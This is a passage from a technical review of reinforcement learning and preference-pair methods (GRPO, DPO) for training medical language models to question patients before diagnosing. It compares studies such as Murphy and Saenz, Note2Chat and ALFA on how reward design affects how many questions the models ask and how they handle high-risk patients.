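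The doctor model was MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google with about four billion parameters. GRPO ran for 60 steps. Murphy and Saenz then tested each version on 60 new cases from the same simulator, with 12 attempts at each case, and scored all versions by $R$, regardless of the bonuses used in training.

The two main measures are value and support. Value is the average of $R$. Support is the share of cases in which at least one of the 12 attempts scored within 0.03 of the best policy. A model with high support can find a near-optimal result but may seldom do so. For example, a model that succeeds in 20% of its attempts has a 93% chance of at least one success in 12. A good score can also come from a lucky guess. In the chest pain case, choosing emergency treatment after a single question would have scored 0.92, which is better than the best policy.

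### Acute diagnosis with an outcome reward

The table shows the results for acute diagnosis, where the best policy asks about 3.9 questions. The fourth column is the overall value with the penalty for asking questions added back, so it reflects only the quality of the decisions.

| Training | Overall value | Questions | Value before charge | High-risk value | Support, moderate cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
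| None | 0.251 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.160 | 0.26 |
| Outcome reward | 0.285 | 1.8 | 0.34 | 0.098 | 0.38 |
| Outcome reward plus information credit | 0.313 | 2.1 | 0.38 | 0.157 | 0.67 |
| Explore, then decide (step 40) | 0.329 | 4.4 | 0.46 | 0.248 | 0.63 |
| Explore, then decide (step 60) | 0.304 | 5.0 | 0.45 | 0.158 | 0.74 |

The second and third rows are averages of three training runs. The others come from one run or, in the first row, from the untrained model.

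The untrained model already asked too few questions, and the outcome reward made it ask even fewer. Asking fewer questions accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.034 gain in overall value, so the decisions themselves improved only slightly. Support on moderate cases rose from 0.26 to 0.38, but it varied widely between runs.

Murphy and Saenz give the example of a high-risk patient with abdominal pain. The best policy asks four questions, chooses emergency treatment and scores 0.83. In half of its attempts, a model trained with the outcome reward asked one question and admitted the patient, which scored 0.17.

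High-risk value fell from 0.160 to 0.098. Only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so this fall lowers the overall average by just 0.002. Having so few cases also makes the fall hard to interpret. High-risk support dropped from 0.50 to 0.33 because, in one of the three runs, the trained model could no longer handle the one emergency that the untrained model sometimes handled. Murphy and Saenz treat this as an illustration rather than a precise estimate.

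### Outcome rewards in other tasks

A different kind of experiment supports the idea that outcome rewards can teach a model to rely less on its questions. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used MediQ, a test in which a model questions a simulated patient before choosing an answer to a medical question. During training with an outcome reward, the model's score rose, but the number of new facts it obtained per question did not. Replacing every answer from the patient with "Unknown" lowered the untrained model's score from 41.25 to 30.5, but the trained model's only from 61.0 to 55.5. The trained model had become better at answering from the opening description, and the consultation contributed less to its score.

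Zou and colleagues attribute this to two problems that each keep the model from fixing the other. A good question earns no reward if the model fails to use the answer, and the model can't learn to use answers if its questions produce little information. They addressed both by shifting credit within each attempt towards questions that produced new evidence and updates that moved the model closer to the truth. On MediQ, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 61.25 with this method and 50.5 with ordinary training on the outcome. The best sequence of questions on MediQ is unknown, so the experiment cannot show how far either model was from it.

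Outcome rewards do not always have this effect. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) took mathematical problems that a program had already solved and turned them into thousands of business-like tasks, such as deciding how much stock to order when demand is unknown. The model had to discover the relevant numbers before committing itself. GRPO used only the final result as the reward, scaled so that a simple default policy scored 0 and the best possible result scored 1. A 35-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 0.204 to 0.815. In one example, the untrained model inspected four of eight items before acting, while the trained model inspected all eight. In another, only the trained model stopped gathering information before the cost became too high.

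Most of that improvement, though, probably came from learning to plan over many steps rather than from gathering information better. When Shen and colleagues gave the model all the hidden numbers at the start, training raised its score from 0.231 to 0.875, almost the same gain. Having to find the numbers lowered its score by only 0.03 before training and 0.06 afterwards.

The examples still show that an outcome reward can teach a model to gather information before it acts. This may be because the default policy received no reward, whereas in acute diagnosis an intermediate decision scored reasonably well on most patients. The model's size may also have helped, since it was much larger than MedGemma-4B. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

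### Credit for useful questions

Information credit, the bonus for reducing uncertainty about the patient's condition, gave better results in acute diagnosis than the outcome reward alone. The clearest gain was on moderate cases, which made up 35 of the 60. Support on these cases was 0.67 with information credit (standard deviation between runs 0.10) and 0.38 with the outcome reward alone (0.18). The difference in overall value was small, 0.313 against 0.285, and the ranges of the runs overlap.

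With the credit, the model asked 2.1 questions on average, still fewer than before training, and only 1.1 to 1.5 in the two high-risk cases. High-risk support stayed at 0.50 in all three runs, but each time the supported case was the one the untrained model could already handle.

The effect may be modest partly because training credits the whole consultation rather than individual questions. *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tested what happens when each question is credited separately. The model had to find a secret number by asking about its properties, such as whether it was even. The reward for each question was mainly the share of remaining candidates that the answer ruled out. One version of training added up the rewards and applied the total to every turn. The other compared each turn's reward with the rewards for the same turn in other attempts.

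Trained on the total reward, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 14.7% of the games, up from 8.0% before training. Trained with separate credit, it solved 45.3%. The share of questions that ruled out nothing hardly changed with the total reward, at 39.2%, but fell to 18.6% with separate credit. The rewards were the same, so the difference came from how the training assigned them.

A reference program solved 86.2% of the games, but it could see the secret number while choosing its questions, so its score is not a fair measure of the best possible play. The game also has no rare cases in which a wrong decision is much worse than usual, which is the feature that matters most in acute diagnosis.

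Another possible improvement is to reward a question's expected gain instead of the gain from the answer it received. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) compared the two in the game Twenty Questions and found that training with the expected gain worked better. To calculate the expected gain over a fixed list of possible objects, they used a larger language model to estimate the probability of each answer for each object.

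### Separating questions from decisions

Murphy and Saenz also tried training the doctor model in two phases. In the first, it could ask questions but not decide, and it earned rewards for findings that revealed the hidden condition. In the second, it decided using only the findings from the first phase. Each phase had its own updates, so the incentive to stop early no longer competed directly with the incentive to ask.

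This produced the highest high-risk value in the table, 0.248, and near-optimal attempts in both high-risk cases. But Murphy and Saenz chose the step-40 version by looking at the test results, which favours versions that scored well by chance. By step 60, high-risk value had fallen back to 0.158, about the same as with information credit, and the model was asking 5.0 questions. The extra questions burdened patients who needed little investigation, and support on the mildest cases fell from 0.48 to 0.04.

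The two-phase model still made the best decisions on average at both steps, before subtracting the penalty for questions. Whether it was the better model overall depends on the size of that penalty. If the penalty were 0.02 per question instead of 0.03 and both models behaved as before, the step-60 version would have a value of 0.35, against 0.33 for the model with information credit. At 0.03, the model with information credit has the higher value. The penalty is an invented number, and a hospital would have to decide how much delay it would accept to avoid one missed emergency. This comparison also rests on a single run of the two-phase method.

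### How much credit to give

In the dosing task, Murphy and Saenz varied $\lambda$, the weight of the information credit. The best policy asks about 2.8 questions on average.

| Training | Questions | Attempts with one question | Overall value | Value before charge | Value, high clot risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.76 | 74% | −0.022 | 0.06 | 0.396 |
| $\lambda = 0$ (outcome reward only) | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 | 0.03 | 0.627 |
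| $\lambda = 0.03$ | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 | 0.03 | 0.825 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 | 0.04 | 0.556 |
| $\lambda = 0.2$ | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 | 0.03 | 0.446 |

A useful question in this task reduces entropy by about 0.33 nats. If the entropy reduction is given a weight of 0.03, the bonus for the question is 0.01, which is less than the 0.03 penalty for asking. With a weight of 0.1, the bonus is 0.033, just above the penalty. With 0.2, it is 0.066, so asking increases the model's reward even if the answer makes no difference to the dose. The number of questions followed this pattern closely, except that it was slightly lower with a weight of 0.03 than with no bonus.

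Murphy and Saenz consider 0.1 the best calibrated weight because the model's average number of questions is then close to the best policy's. That average is misleading because the model still asked only one question in 62% of attempts. It must therefore have averaged more than five in the other 38%, in a task with only six findings. The untrained model's average was also nearly right, but its questions were spread even more unevenly across attempts.

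None of the trained versions scored higher than the untrained model on decisions, before subtracting the penalty for asking questions. The model trained with the outcome reward alone made worse decisions, and its overall value rose only because it asked fewer questions. Murphy and Saenz point out that questions have limited value in this task, since the best policy scores only 0.075 more than always giving the same dose.

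The last column shows that results for high-risk patients can mislead too. Value was highest for the six patients at high risk of clots when the model asked the fewest questions. According to Murphy and Saenz, the model was treating aggressively without assessing each patient's risk. This approach suits patients likely to form clots but endangers those likely to bleed.

### GRPO after supervised training

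In the refill task, Murphy and Saenz applied GRPO after SFT. The SFT used 800 example consultations that followed the best policy or a safety checklist. It raised high-risk value from 0.151 to 0.195 and the number of questions from 2.2 to 2.8, but overall value fell from 0.386 to 0.318.

GRPO with the outcome reward then raised overall value to 0.431, but the average number of questions fell to 1.3 and high-risk value fell to 0.032. Information credit gave similar results, with an overall value of 0.415, an average of 1.6 questions and a high-risk value of 0.043. Both versions did worse with high-risk patients than the model had before any training. The test included seven such patients, and each version had one run.

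Overall value rose by 0.113 under the outcome reward, and asking fewer questions directly accounts for only 0.045 of that. The rest must have come from decisions that scored better on average, probably for the lower-risk patients who made up most of the test. GRPO therefore improved the average result while doing worse for a small group that carried little weight in it. Rubric rewards, by contrast, can make consultations longer.

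High-risk support stayed at 1.00 while high-risk value fell sharply. A developer who looked only at overall value and support would have judged the training run a success. The damage also depended partly on when training stopped. At an early checkpoint, the version with information credit still had a high-risk value of 0.205, while the version with the outcome reward alone had already fallen to −0.007.

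### Training data without emergencies

Murphy and Saenz next asked whether GRPO can make up for a gap in the SFT data. They returned to acute diagnosis and removed some or all of the high-risk consultations from the SFT examples. For this experiment, they enlarged the test to 200 cases, 14 of them high-risk.

With all the high-risk examples removed, the model never chose emergency treatment. With 30% of them kept, it chose emergency treatment in 21% of sampled attempts. On the usual measures, the second model looked good: its support was 0.93 across all cases, and its average score was 0.337. Among high-risk patients, however, its value was −0.285. For every high-risk patient, at least one of its 12 attempts was near-optimal, but its typical attempt was bad.

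Murphy and Saenz tried to repair this model with two kinds of GRPO. Information credit raised high-risk value to 0.092, but the model now asked only 1.4 questions in high-risk cases and produced a near-optimal attempt for just two of the 14 patients. It avoided the worst results more often without learning to handle emergencies properly. The two-phase method raised high-risk value to 0.040, with near-optimal attempts for five of the 14 patients. The model asked 4.3 questions on average, and support on the mildest cases fell from 0.92 to 0.16. Both methods lowered overall value.

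Training on synthetic consultations would leave the same gap if the program that generates them rarely produced emergencies. The result does not show that GRPO can't close such a gap. The training settings that Murphy and Saenz report imply about 240 cases per run. If emergencies were as common as in the two test sets, only 8 to 17 of those cases were high-risk, which is very few to learn from. Murphy and Saenz suggest adding targeted examples or sampling high-risk cases more often, but they tested neither. They also did not try to repair the model with the outcome reward alone.

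### Two checks before training

Murphy and Saenz propose two inexpensive checks before reinforcement learning begins. The first asks whether questions are worth anything in the task. It compares the value of the best policy with the value of the best single decision made for everyone without asking:

$$\text{gap} = V_{\text{best}} - \max_a \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[U(\mu,a)\big].$$

If the gap is close to zero, even perfect questioning would hardly improve the result. It was 0.161 in acute diagnosis and 0.075 in dosing. The second check, made before GRPO starts, tests whether the model ever produces the desired behaviour. If it never does, GRPO has no successful attempt to reinforce. The model whose SFT data had no emergencies failed this check, so it needed better examples before GRPO.

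Passing both checks does not make the training safe. Acute diagnosis passed both, but the outcome reward still reduced the number of questions. The model that kept 30% of the emergencies passed the second check easily, but neither repair worked. The second check would be more informative if it included the success rate, because one success in 12 attempts and 12 in 12 both count as full support.

The checks are harder to apply outside an artificial task. The first requires the probability of each finding and a value for every decision, and the second requires a way to recognise a near-optimal consultation.

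These experiments also used only one small model, and most results come from a single run. No clinician validated the table of values, and real patients do not answer every question with a reliable yes or no. The results are therefore weak evidence of how common or severe these faults would be in a larger system. Murphy and Saenz plan to repeat the main comparisons with a 27-billion-parameter model and to have a clinician review the consultations without knowing how each model was trained.

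### Copying the best questions

If a program can compute good questions, a doctor model might simply learn to imitate them. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) took this approach with three puzzles: working out hidden electronic circuits, finding which film a user would like and guessing a secret word. Their teacher was a program that tracked the probability of each possible solution and always asked the question with the highest expected information gain. It looked only one question ahead, so its policy was not necessarily the best, but its estimates were close to exact calculations.

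An eight-billion-parameter model learned to write down the teacher program's beliefs before each question. Training raised the share of circuits it solved within the 18-question limit from 0% to 93%. The average number of guesses it needed to find the word fell from 32 to 3.4, compared with 2.3 for the teacher. Copying the questions alone was enough for the circuits, where the answers directly reveal most of the solution. The written beliefs helped more when the model had to draw a conclusion from the answers. A 70-billion-parameter language model was a worse teacher than the program.

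The skill did not carry over to a puzzle the model had not trained on, but other studies have found transfer to new tasks. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, trained models on Twenty Questions with a mixture of expected information gain and an outcome reward. Their seven-billion-parameter model more than doubled its success rate in the game and also improved on MediQ, without medical training. Kriz and colleagues found a similar transfer from Twenty Questions to MediQ.

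These two studies used reinforcement learning on a game in ordinary language, while Li and colleagues used imitation on puzzles with rigid formats. Either difference could explain why the results disagree. Hartmann and colleagues also had the model they were training list the possible answers and estimate their probabilities, so errors in either could affect its reward.

A developer can avoid training by calculating the value of several candidate questions during the conversation. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) did this for a version of Battleship in which players ask questions about hidden ships. A program translated each question into code and ran it on many possible arrangements of the ships to measure the expected information gain. Choosing questions this way raised the gain per question to as much as 94.2% of the theoretical maximum, but it requires computation at every turn.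 Hartmann and colleagues report that their trained model cost less than a twenty-fifth as much to run as a competing method that calculates the value of questions during the game.

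## Training on pairs of better and worse consultations

Outside an artificial task, no program can compute the best question to ask a patient. But a developer can judge which of two attempts went better, and DPO requires only that judgement. The attempts may be whole consultations, single steps in a consultation or single questions. The choice of what to compare matters because DPO mostly teaches a doctor model the differences between the two attempts.

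### Whole consultations

Zhou and colleagues built Note2Chat from discharge notes in MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records. They chose ten conditions with overlapping symptoms, including heart failure, pneumonia, asthma and cellulitis, a skin infection. The notes covered 4,972 patients, 4,472 for training and 500 for testing. They took the complaint, the diagnosis and the findings in the history of the illness from each note, but left out laboratory results and treatments, which a doctor would not yet know while taking the history.

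GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, then wrote a consultation for each training note. It first drew up a decision tree leading from the findings to possible diagnoses, then wrote the dialogue to follow it. In a second pass, a language model looked for findings the dialogue had missed and added a question to bring out each one. It also corrected places where the doctor mentioned something the patient had not yet said.

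The consultations are too tidy because the model that wrote the doctor's questions already had the answers. A doctor model that only imitates them gets little practice in responding when a patient says "I don't know".

To address this, Zhou and colleagues had the doctor model hold its own consultations. After SFT on the written dialogues, the model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, questioned a simulated patient about 15 times per case. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, played the patient, with instructions to answer in one sentence, reveal only what was asked, and say "I don't know" if the note did not contain the answer. For each case, they kept a consultation that reached the right diagnosis and brought out the most findings, and added it to the SFT data.

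The preference pairs came from 15 consultations per case, each with the score

$$R = \text{recall} + \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{recall}_{\max}}\left(1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{5}\right) - \frac{\alpha T}{2}.$$

Recall is the share of the note's findings that the consultation brought out, and $\text{recall}_{\max}$ is the highest recall among the sampled consultations. The rank is the position of the correct diagnosis in the model's list of five, counting from zero. If the correct diagnosis is not on the list, the score is zero. $T$ is the number of turns, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for length. Multiplying the diagnosis term by recall reduces the reward for a lucky guess.

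A consultation counted as good if it scored more than one standard deviation above the average for its case, and as bad if it scored more than one below. Zhou and colleagues used these labels, rather than physicians' choices, to match each good consultation with up to two bad ones, which gave 11,403 pairs.

The table shows the results on the 500 test patients. The last three rows are for a second version of the method, which treats each turn as a separate problem.

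| Training | Findings brought out | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis in top three | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 38.8% | 63.2% | 10.3 |
| SFT on written consultations | 30.1% | 53.0% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| + sampled consultations | 39.2% | 62.8% | 81.6% | 15.8 |
| + DPO on whole consultations | 55.4% | 62.0% | 82.6% | 27.5 |
| SFT, turn by turn | 37.5% | 54.8% | 70.4% | 19.8 |
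| + sampled consultations | 44.8% | 60.8% | 75.4% | 20.5 |
| + DPO on single turns | 46.2% | 70.0% | 84.4% | 17.3 |

In the first version, training the model on the best of its own sampled consultations raised the share of cases in which it ranked the right diagnosis first by almost ten percentage points, while DPO left that share about the same. Some of the earlier gain may come from having more training data, since the sampled consultations doubled the number of examples.

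DPO led the model to uncover many more findings, but it also lengthened consultations from 15.8 turns to 27.5, even though the score penalised length. Before DPO, each turn uncovered an average of 2.5% of the findings. The extra turns uncovered about 1.4% each and did not help the model rank the right diagnosis first.

Zhou and colleagues blame the single label on each consultation, which does not show the model where it should have stopped. The score may also have contributed, because it counts recall twice. Unless the penalty for length is large, the better consultation in a pair will often be the longer one. A physician may want a long and thorough history for a hospital admission, but Zhou and colleagues had hoped that DPO would make the consultations more concise.

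### Treating each turn as a separate problem

In the second version of Note2Chat, the doctor model writes a hidden note before each reply. The note summarises what the patient has said so far and gives the reason for the next question or diagnosis. The summary lets a developer train the model on a single turn from the middle of a consultation, even if the rest of it went badly.

At each turn, the doctor model produced ten candidate replies. A question scored 1 if the simulated patient's answer revealed a new finding from the note, and 0 otherwise. A diagnosis scored the recall so far multiplied by $1 - \text{rank}/5$. Zhou and colleagues paired the highest-scoring replies with the lowest-scoring ones, which gave 95,811 pairs.

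Under these scores, a question that reveals a new finding ranks above any diagnosis, because a diagnosis can't score more than the recall so far, which is below 1 while findings remain. A correct diagnosis ranks above a question that reveals nothing. Training on these pairs therefore teaches the model to keep asking questions while they reveal new findings and to diagnose once they don't. DPO shortened these consultations from 20.5 turns to 17.3 and raised the share with the right diagnosis ranked first from 60.8% to 70.0%.

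The scores also have two weaknesses. First, every finding in the note has the same value. For the woman with swollen lips, learning that her pill is lisinopril would score no higher than learning that she has eaten nothing new. Second, the protection against lucky guesses nearly disappears. DPO uses only the order of the scores, and all ten candidates at a turn share the same recall so far, so multiplying a diagnosis's score by that recall never changes which candidate ranks first unless the model has found nothing. An early guess loses only if another candidate reveals something new.

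The finer labels may not have caused the improvement, because the turn-level version also had eight times as many pairs and wrote hidden notes. The notes alone did not help with diagnosis, since before DPO the turn-level version put the right diagnosis first slightly less often than the other version. The gain came during DPO, from the finer labels, the larger number of pairs or both.

Zhou and colleagues show two consultations with the same patient, a liver transplant recipient with chest pain, fever and a sore throat. The turn-level model asked about the patient's bowels twice after the patient had mentioned a loose stool. It never asked specifically about coughing or shortness of breath, yet it ranked pneumonia first, and Zhou and colleagues count its diagnosis as correct. The model trained on whole consultations did ask about difficulty breathing. A score based on the final diagnosis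 would not distinguish the two consultations.

Both versions did better than GPT-4o, which put the right diagnosis first in 49.0% of cases. But they had been trained on the same ten conditions used in the test, with the same simulated patient, and the model that played the patient also judged which findings each consultation had brought out. DoctorAgent-RL, which Feng and colleagues had trained on informal online consultations, scored only 35.6% in this test. Zhou and colleagues attribute its low score to the difference between those consultations and hospital notes. Note2Chat could similarly lose accuracy if it were used in an online clinic. Zhou and colleagues also compared Note2Chat with one practising clinician on 20 simulated cases and found similar performance, a result they describe as "far from conclusive".

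### Judging a step by where it leads

A question may reveal nothing immediately and still lead to the right diagnosis later. In *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) score each step by the result of the whole diagnosis. Their model, DxDirector-7B, directs the diagnosis while a physician assists. At each step, it reasons about what to find out next and writes a question. It answers questions about medical knowledge itself and passes the physician any that require an examination, a test or a conversation with the patient.

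The model first learned this format by imitating 10,178 worked examples that the OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1-preview had written from medical exam questions. Xu and colleagues used 2,000 of these examples to create the preference pairs. At each step, the model produced three alternatives and continued each one to a final answer. An alternative scored 0 if its final answer was wrong and $10/\gamma$ if it was right, where $\gamma$ is the number of requests to the physician. For example, a correct answer after two requests scored 5. The best alternative became the starting point for the next step. This process produced 23,608 training samples. The DPO loss included the reasoning before each question because Xu and colleagues expected better reasoning to lead to better questions.

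Since DPO ignores the size of the difference, this score only ranks right answers above wrong ones and, among right answers, those with fewer requests above those with more. Preferring fewer requests could encourage premature closure. With the woman who takes "a blood pressure pill", an attempt that assumes the pill is lisinopril would beat one in which the physician asks, if both reach the right answer. Over many cases, the pairs discourage guesses that are usually wrong, but they would still favour a guess that is right for most patients and dangerous for a few.

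DxDirector-7B made about three requests per case, while commercial models made between four and eight and open-weight medical models often made nearly ten. It also correctly diagnosed 63.5% of the 1,500 real cases in ClinicalBench, against 46.7% for the best of the other models. On a much larger set of rare diseases, the figures were 36.2% and 33.0%. These comparisons tested only the finished model against other models, so they do not show how much of its advantage came from the preference pairs and how much from the worked examples.

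GPT-4o stood in for the physician and answered DxDirector-7B's requests from the details of each case. Xu and colleagues counted a request as useful if it appeared in the original case report, and 97% to 98% of requests met that standard. A sensible test would count as useless if the original doctors had never ordered it.

Another evaluation of DxDirector-7B used the records of 160 hospital inpatients. Language models replayed the recorded behaviour of the patients and specialists, and two judge models decided whether DxDirector-7B's diagnosis could replace the specialist's. The judge models accepted it as a replacement in 75% of cases in cardiovascular medicine, 60% to 67% in five other departments, and fewer than half in dermatology and general surgery.

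### An early method based on physicians' rules

Researchers have judged a doctor's reply by the turns that follow it since the first uses of DPO in medicine. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Physician Diagnostic Logic into Large Language Models*, observed that medical chatbots tended either to diagnose too soon or to keep asking questions without reaching a diagnosis. They suspected the human preferences used in training were the cause. Some physicians gather information first, while others propose a likely diagnosis early and then test it. A model that learns from both may have no consistent strategy.

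They therefore drew up a single flowchart from physicians' expertise and turned it into six rules. Annotators marked how well segments of online consultations followed each rule, and the researchers trained a model to give similar marks. A rule late in the flowchart counted for little if the doctor had skipped an earlier one.

The pairs came from 4,000 recorded conversations, each cut off at some point. One candidate reply was the real doctor's, and ChatGPT wrote the other. The marking model scored each reply together with the next few turns. Those turns came from the recording for the doctor's reply, but ChatGPT had to generate them for its own, including what the patient said.

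Dou and colleagues tested the result on 72 cases from a textbook, with GPT-4 as the patient and two doctors marking the consultations against a checklist. After DPO, the share of key symptoms that one model covered rose from 10.8% to 24.1%, and its share of correct diagnoses rose from 39.1% to 56.7%. When the pairs depended only on the immediate reply, correct diagnoses reached 47.7%, so looking ahead helped. When they added up the six marks instead of applying the rules in order, correct diagnoses fell to 42.6%, and the model asked less about symptoms because only one of the six rules encouraged it to.

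Even the best version missed about three-quarters of the key symptoms, partly because each consultation was limited to five exchanges. The flowchart also resolves the disagreement between physicians by imposing one order on all of them, and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations sometimes have to depart from it. Note2Chat and DxDirector-7B rank replies without a flowchart, and their simulated patient or physician answers from a fixed case instead of inventing what happens next.

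### Comparing single questions

The narrowest comparison is between two versions of one question. In *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions*, Li, Mun and colleagues (2025) started with questions that people had asked in reply to posts on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where users describe medical problems. For comparison, they had a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, rewrite each question to be better or worse in one respect at a time.

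Their method, ALFA, uses six such criteria. Three apply to any question: it should be clear, focus on a specific gap in the information, and be something the other person can answer. For example, "Do you have a family history of breast cancer?" is more focused than "Has anyone in your family been sick?" The other three are medical: the question should be medically accurate, help to distinguish between diagnoses, and not lead the patient towards one of them. A doctor would break the last rule by asking the woman with swollen lips, "It started after you ate something, didn't it?"

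The original, improved and worse versions of a question make three pairs. Li and colleagues generated about 80,000 pairs, used a judge model to check whether the rewriting had worked, and discarded the 13.9% that failed. They then trained one model for each of the six qualities and averaged the models' weights.

The test used the MediQ simulator with 302 new multiple-choice questions based on forum posts. Only the part of the system that wrote questions for the simulated patient changed, while a separate part chose the diagnosis. The error rate of the eight-billion-parameter model fell from 27.5% to 11.9%. SFT on the original human questions alone reduced it to 14.9%, so most of the improvement did not require preference pairs. With a three-billion-parameter model, SFT provided less than half of the improvement.

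Li and colleagues also compared DPO with SFT on the same rewritten questions. The small model got 87.7% right with DPO and 83.8% with SFT, a difference of 12 questions. The larger model got 88.1% and 85.8%, a difference of 7. Averaging may explain part of the small model's difference, because a single small model trained on all the pairs together scored 85.0%, only four questions more than SFT.

Avoiding leading questions mattered most of the six qualities. Without the pairs that targeted it, the small model's score fell from 87.7% to 81.8%. Training only on the three general qualities also gave 81.8%, while training only on the medical ones gave 86.1%. Polite, clear and specific questions are therefore not enough if they do not help distinguish between diagnoses.

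ALFA's pairs cannot teach a model when to stop asking questions, because both sides of every pair are questions. The labels also do not depend on what the patient would have answered, so the doctor model can learn that one question is better worded than another, but not whether the better question would have drawn a useful answer.

### A pair that teaches tone

Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, used preference pairs to train for a soothing tone. They took exchanges from a medical website, each with one patient message and one doctor's reply. GPT-4o mini rewrote the patient's message to express fear, anxiety, embarrassment, frustration or distrust, and rewrote the reply to be soothing while keeping its medical content. The soothing version was the preferred reply, and the doctor's original was the rejected one.

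DPO made a small Llama model more comforting. A judge model for emotion scored its replies 0.67 on average, compared with 0.64 after SFT and 0.54 before either. But the DPO model's replies shared fewer words with the doctors' original answers, scoring 23.8 on BLEU-1, a measure of word overlap, compared with 27.3 after SFT. Both scores were well above the original model's 12.8. Word overlap is a crude measure of medical content, so the lower score does not prove that DPO made the advice worse.

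A model can't learn what to ask from these pairs, because the patient speaks once and never answers a question, and the two replies are supposed to contain the same information. In one example, a patient still has ear pain and hearing loss seven years after a ruptured eardrum. The doctor's original reply briefly explains how an eardrum heals. The model's reply expresses sympathy, mentions scar tissue and recommends a closer look at the ears, but it does not ask about discharge, dizziness or when the pain began. Training on thousands of such pairs could produce a doctor model that is kinder but no better at taking a history. If the rewriting dropped a useful question from the original reply, DPO would make the model less likely to ask it.

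### Where DPO improves on imitation

DPO usually follows SFT and takes extra work, so a developer needs to know when it is worth adding. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on four tasks, none of which involved questioning a patient, using two models with seven or eight billion parameters.

DPO helped most clearly on exam questions about diagnosis and treatment, which the models answered without a list of options. Llama 3 answered 7% correctly before training, 28% after SFT and 36% after DPO. The figures for Mistral 7B were 22%, 33% and 40%. In each DPO training pair, the preferred answer was the exam's correct answer and the rejected one was a wrong option chosen at random. DPO also slightly improved summaries of hospital notes, as scored by a judge model.

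DPO had mixed results in sorting messages from patients. Savage and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 when a model misses nothing and raises no false alarms. When the task was to choose between a physician and a medical assistant, DPO raised Llama 3's score from 0.58 to 0.74, and Mistral also improved. When the task was to recognise urgent messages, the closest of these tasks to noticing a red flag, Llama 3's score rose from 0.79 to 0.91, but Mistral's fell from 0.87 to 0.85.

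On a simple task, distinguishing a possible urinary tract infection from white blood cells in the urine without symptoms, SFT alone brought both models close to a perfect score and DPO added no improvement. An earlier version of the study, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024), included a task on which neither method significantly improved scores. The models had to find the cause of low sodium from three laboratory values, and their scores stayed between 0.16 and 0.27.

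Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, while the contrast between good and bad answers helps a model recognise more complex patterns. The benefit on their sorting task is harder to explain this way. The task had only two possible answers, so the right answer already implied the wrong one, and the rejected answer added no information. The benefit may have come from the DPO loss, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, or from the additional training.

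DPO can widen the gap between the probabilities a model assigns to right and wrong answers without changing which one it chooses. In *MedLLM* (2026), Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues applied DPO to a very small medical model with 0.1 billion parameters. The gap widened sharply, but accuracy changed little. They conclude that, at this size, DPO sharpens distinctions the model can already make and does not add knowledge.

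These results are only indirect evidence about history taking. The models received all the information at the start, so the experiments show that DPO can improve how a model uses facts but don't test whether it improves how the model gathers them.

### Answers to questions nobody asked

The main attraction of DPO is practical. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (2025), a comparison of training methods, describes it as relatively simple and stable. Once the pairs exist, training needs no simulated patient, and physicians can read the pairs before the model learns from them. Li and colleagues ran most of their experiments with DPO because it needed less computing power than PPO, the older reinforcement learning method. However, Savage and colleagues found that DPO took two to four times as many hours of computing as SFT, which trains by imitation. That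 figure excludes producing the pairs, for which Note2Chat needed about 67,000 sampled consultations.

The main weakness of fixed pairs is that they give no feedback on questions they do not contain. Li and colleagues had a related problem when testing their models. Their simulated patients answered from forum conversations, which contained only what the patient had volunteered or what others on the forum had asked about. If a doctor model asked a better question, the simulated patient could not answer it.

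This may help to explain an odd result. Li and colleagues also trained a model with PPO. A judge model preferred its questions to the untrained model's in 98% of comparisons, and medical experts preferred them in 86%. Yet it led to the right diagnosis in only 84.4% of cases, compared with 87.7% for the small DPO model, whose questions the judge model had preferred in just 65% of comparisons. The test can't show whether the better questions went unanswered or whether questions that look good to experts don't always help.

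Li and colleagues point out that the part of the system that chose the diagnosis also limited the scores, since it was right in only 86.75% of cases even when it had all the available information. They take scores above this level as a sign that their models' questions guided the reasoning. But the two main DPO models exceeded it by only three and four cases out of 302, which could easily be chance.

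The pairs used for DPO do not have to come from old conversations. Zhou and colleagues had the doctor model try ten replies at each turn and put its questions to a simulated patient, so their pairs include questions that no physician had asked that patient. Step-level pairs also make the comparison fairer than pairs of whole consultations do, because both candidates start from the same conversation. A lucky answer earlier on helps them equally, and the difference in their scores has fewer possible causes.

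This reply is largely right, but sampling finds only questions that the model already sometimes asks. If a doctor model would ask about breathing in 1% of its replies at a given point, ten samples would include that question about 10% of the time, and the three samples in DxDirector-7B's method would include it about 3% of the time. Collecting new pairs as the model changes would help, but Zhou and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both collected theirs from the pre-DPO model.

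Sampling more consultations also adds questions but no new facts about the patient. Suppose the note about the woman with swollen lips says only that she takes "a blood pressure pill". If the doctor model asks for the pill's name, it will get the answer "I don't know" every time, however many consultations the developer runs. Note2Chat's turn-level scoring gives that question 0, the same score as an irrelevant question. If another candidate question elicits any finding in the note, that candidate is preferred, and DPO makes the doctor model less likely to ask the next patient what the pill is called.

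## Rewarding the questions and the final diagnosis

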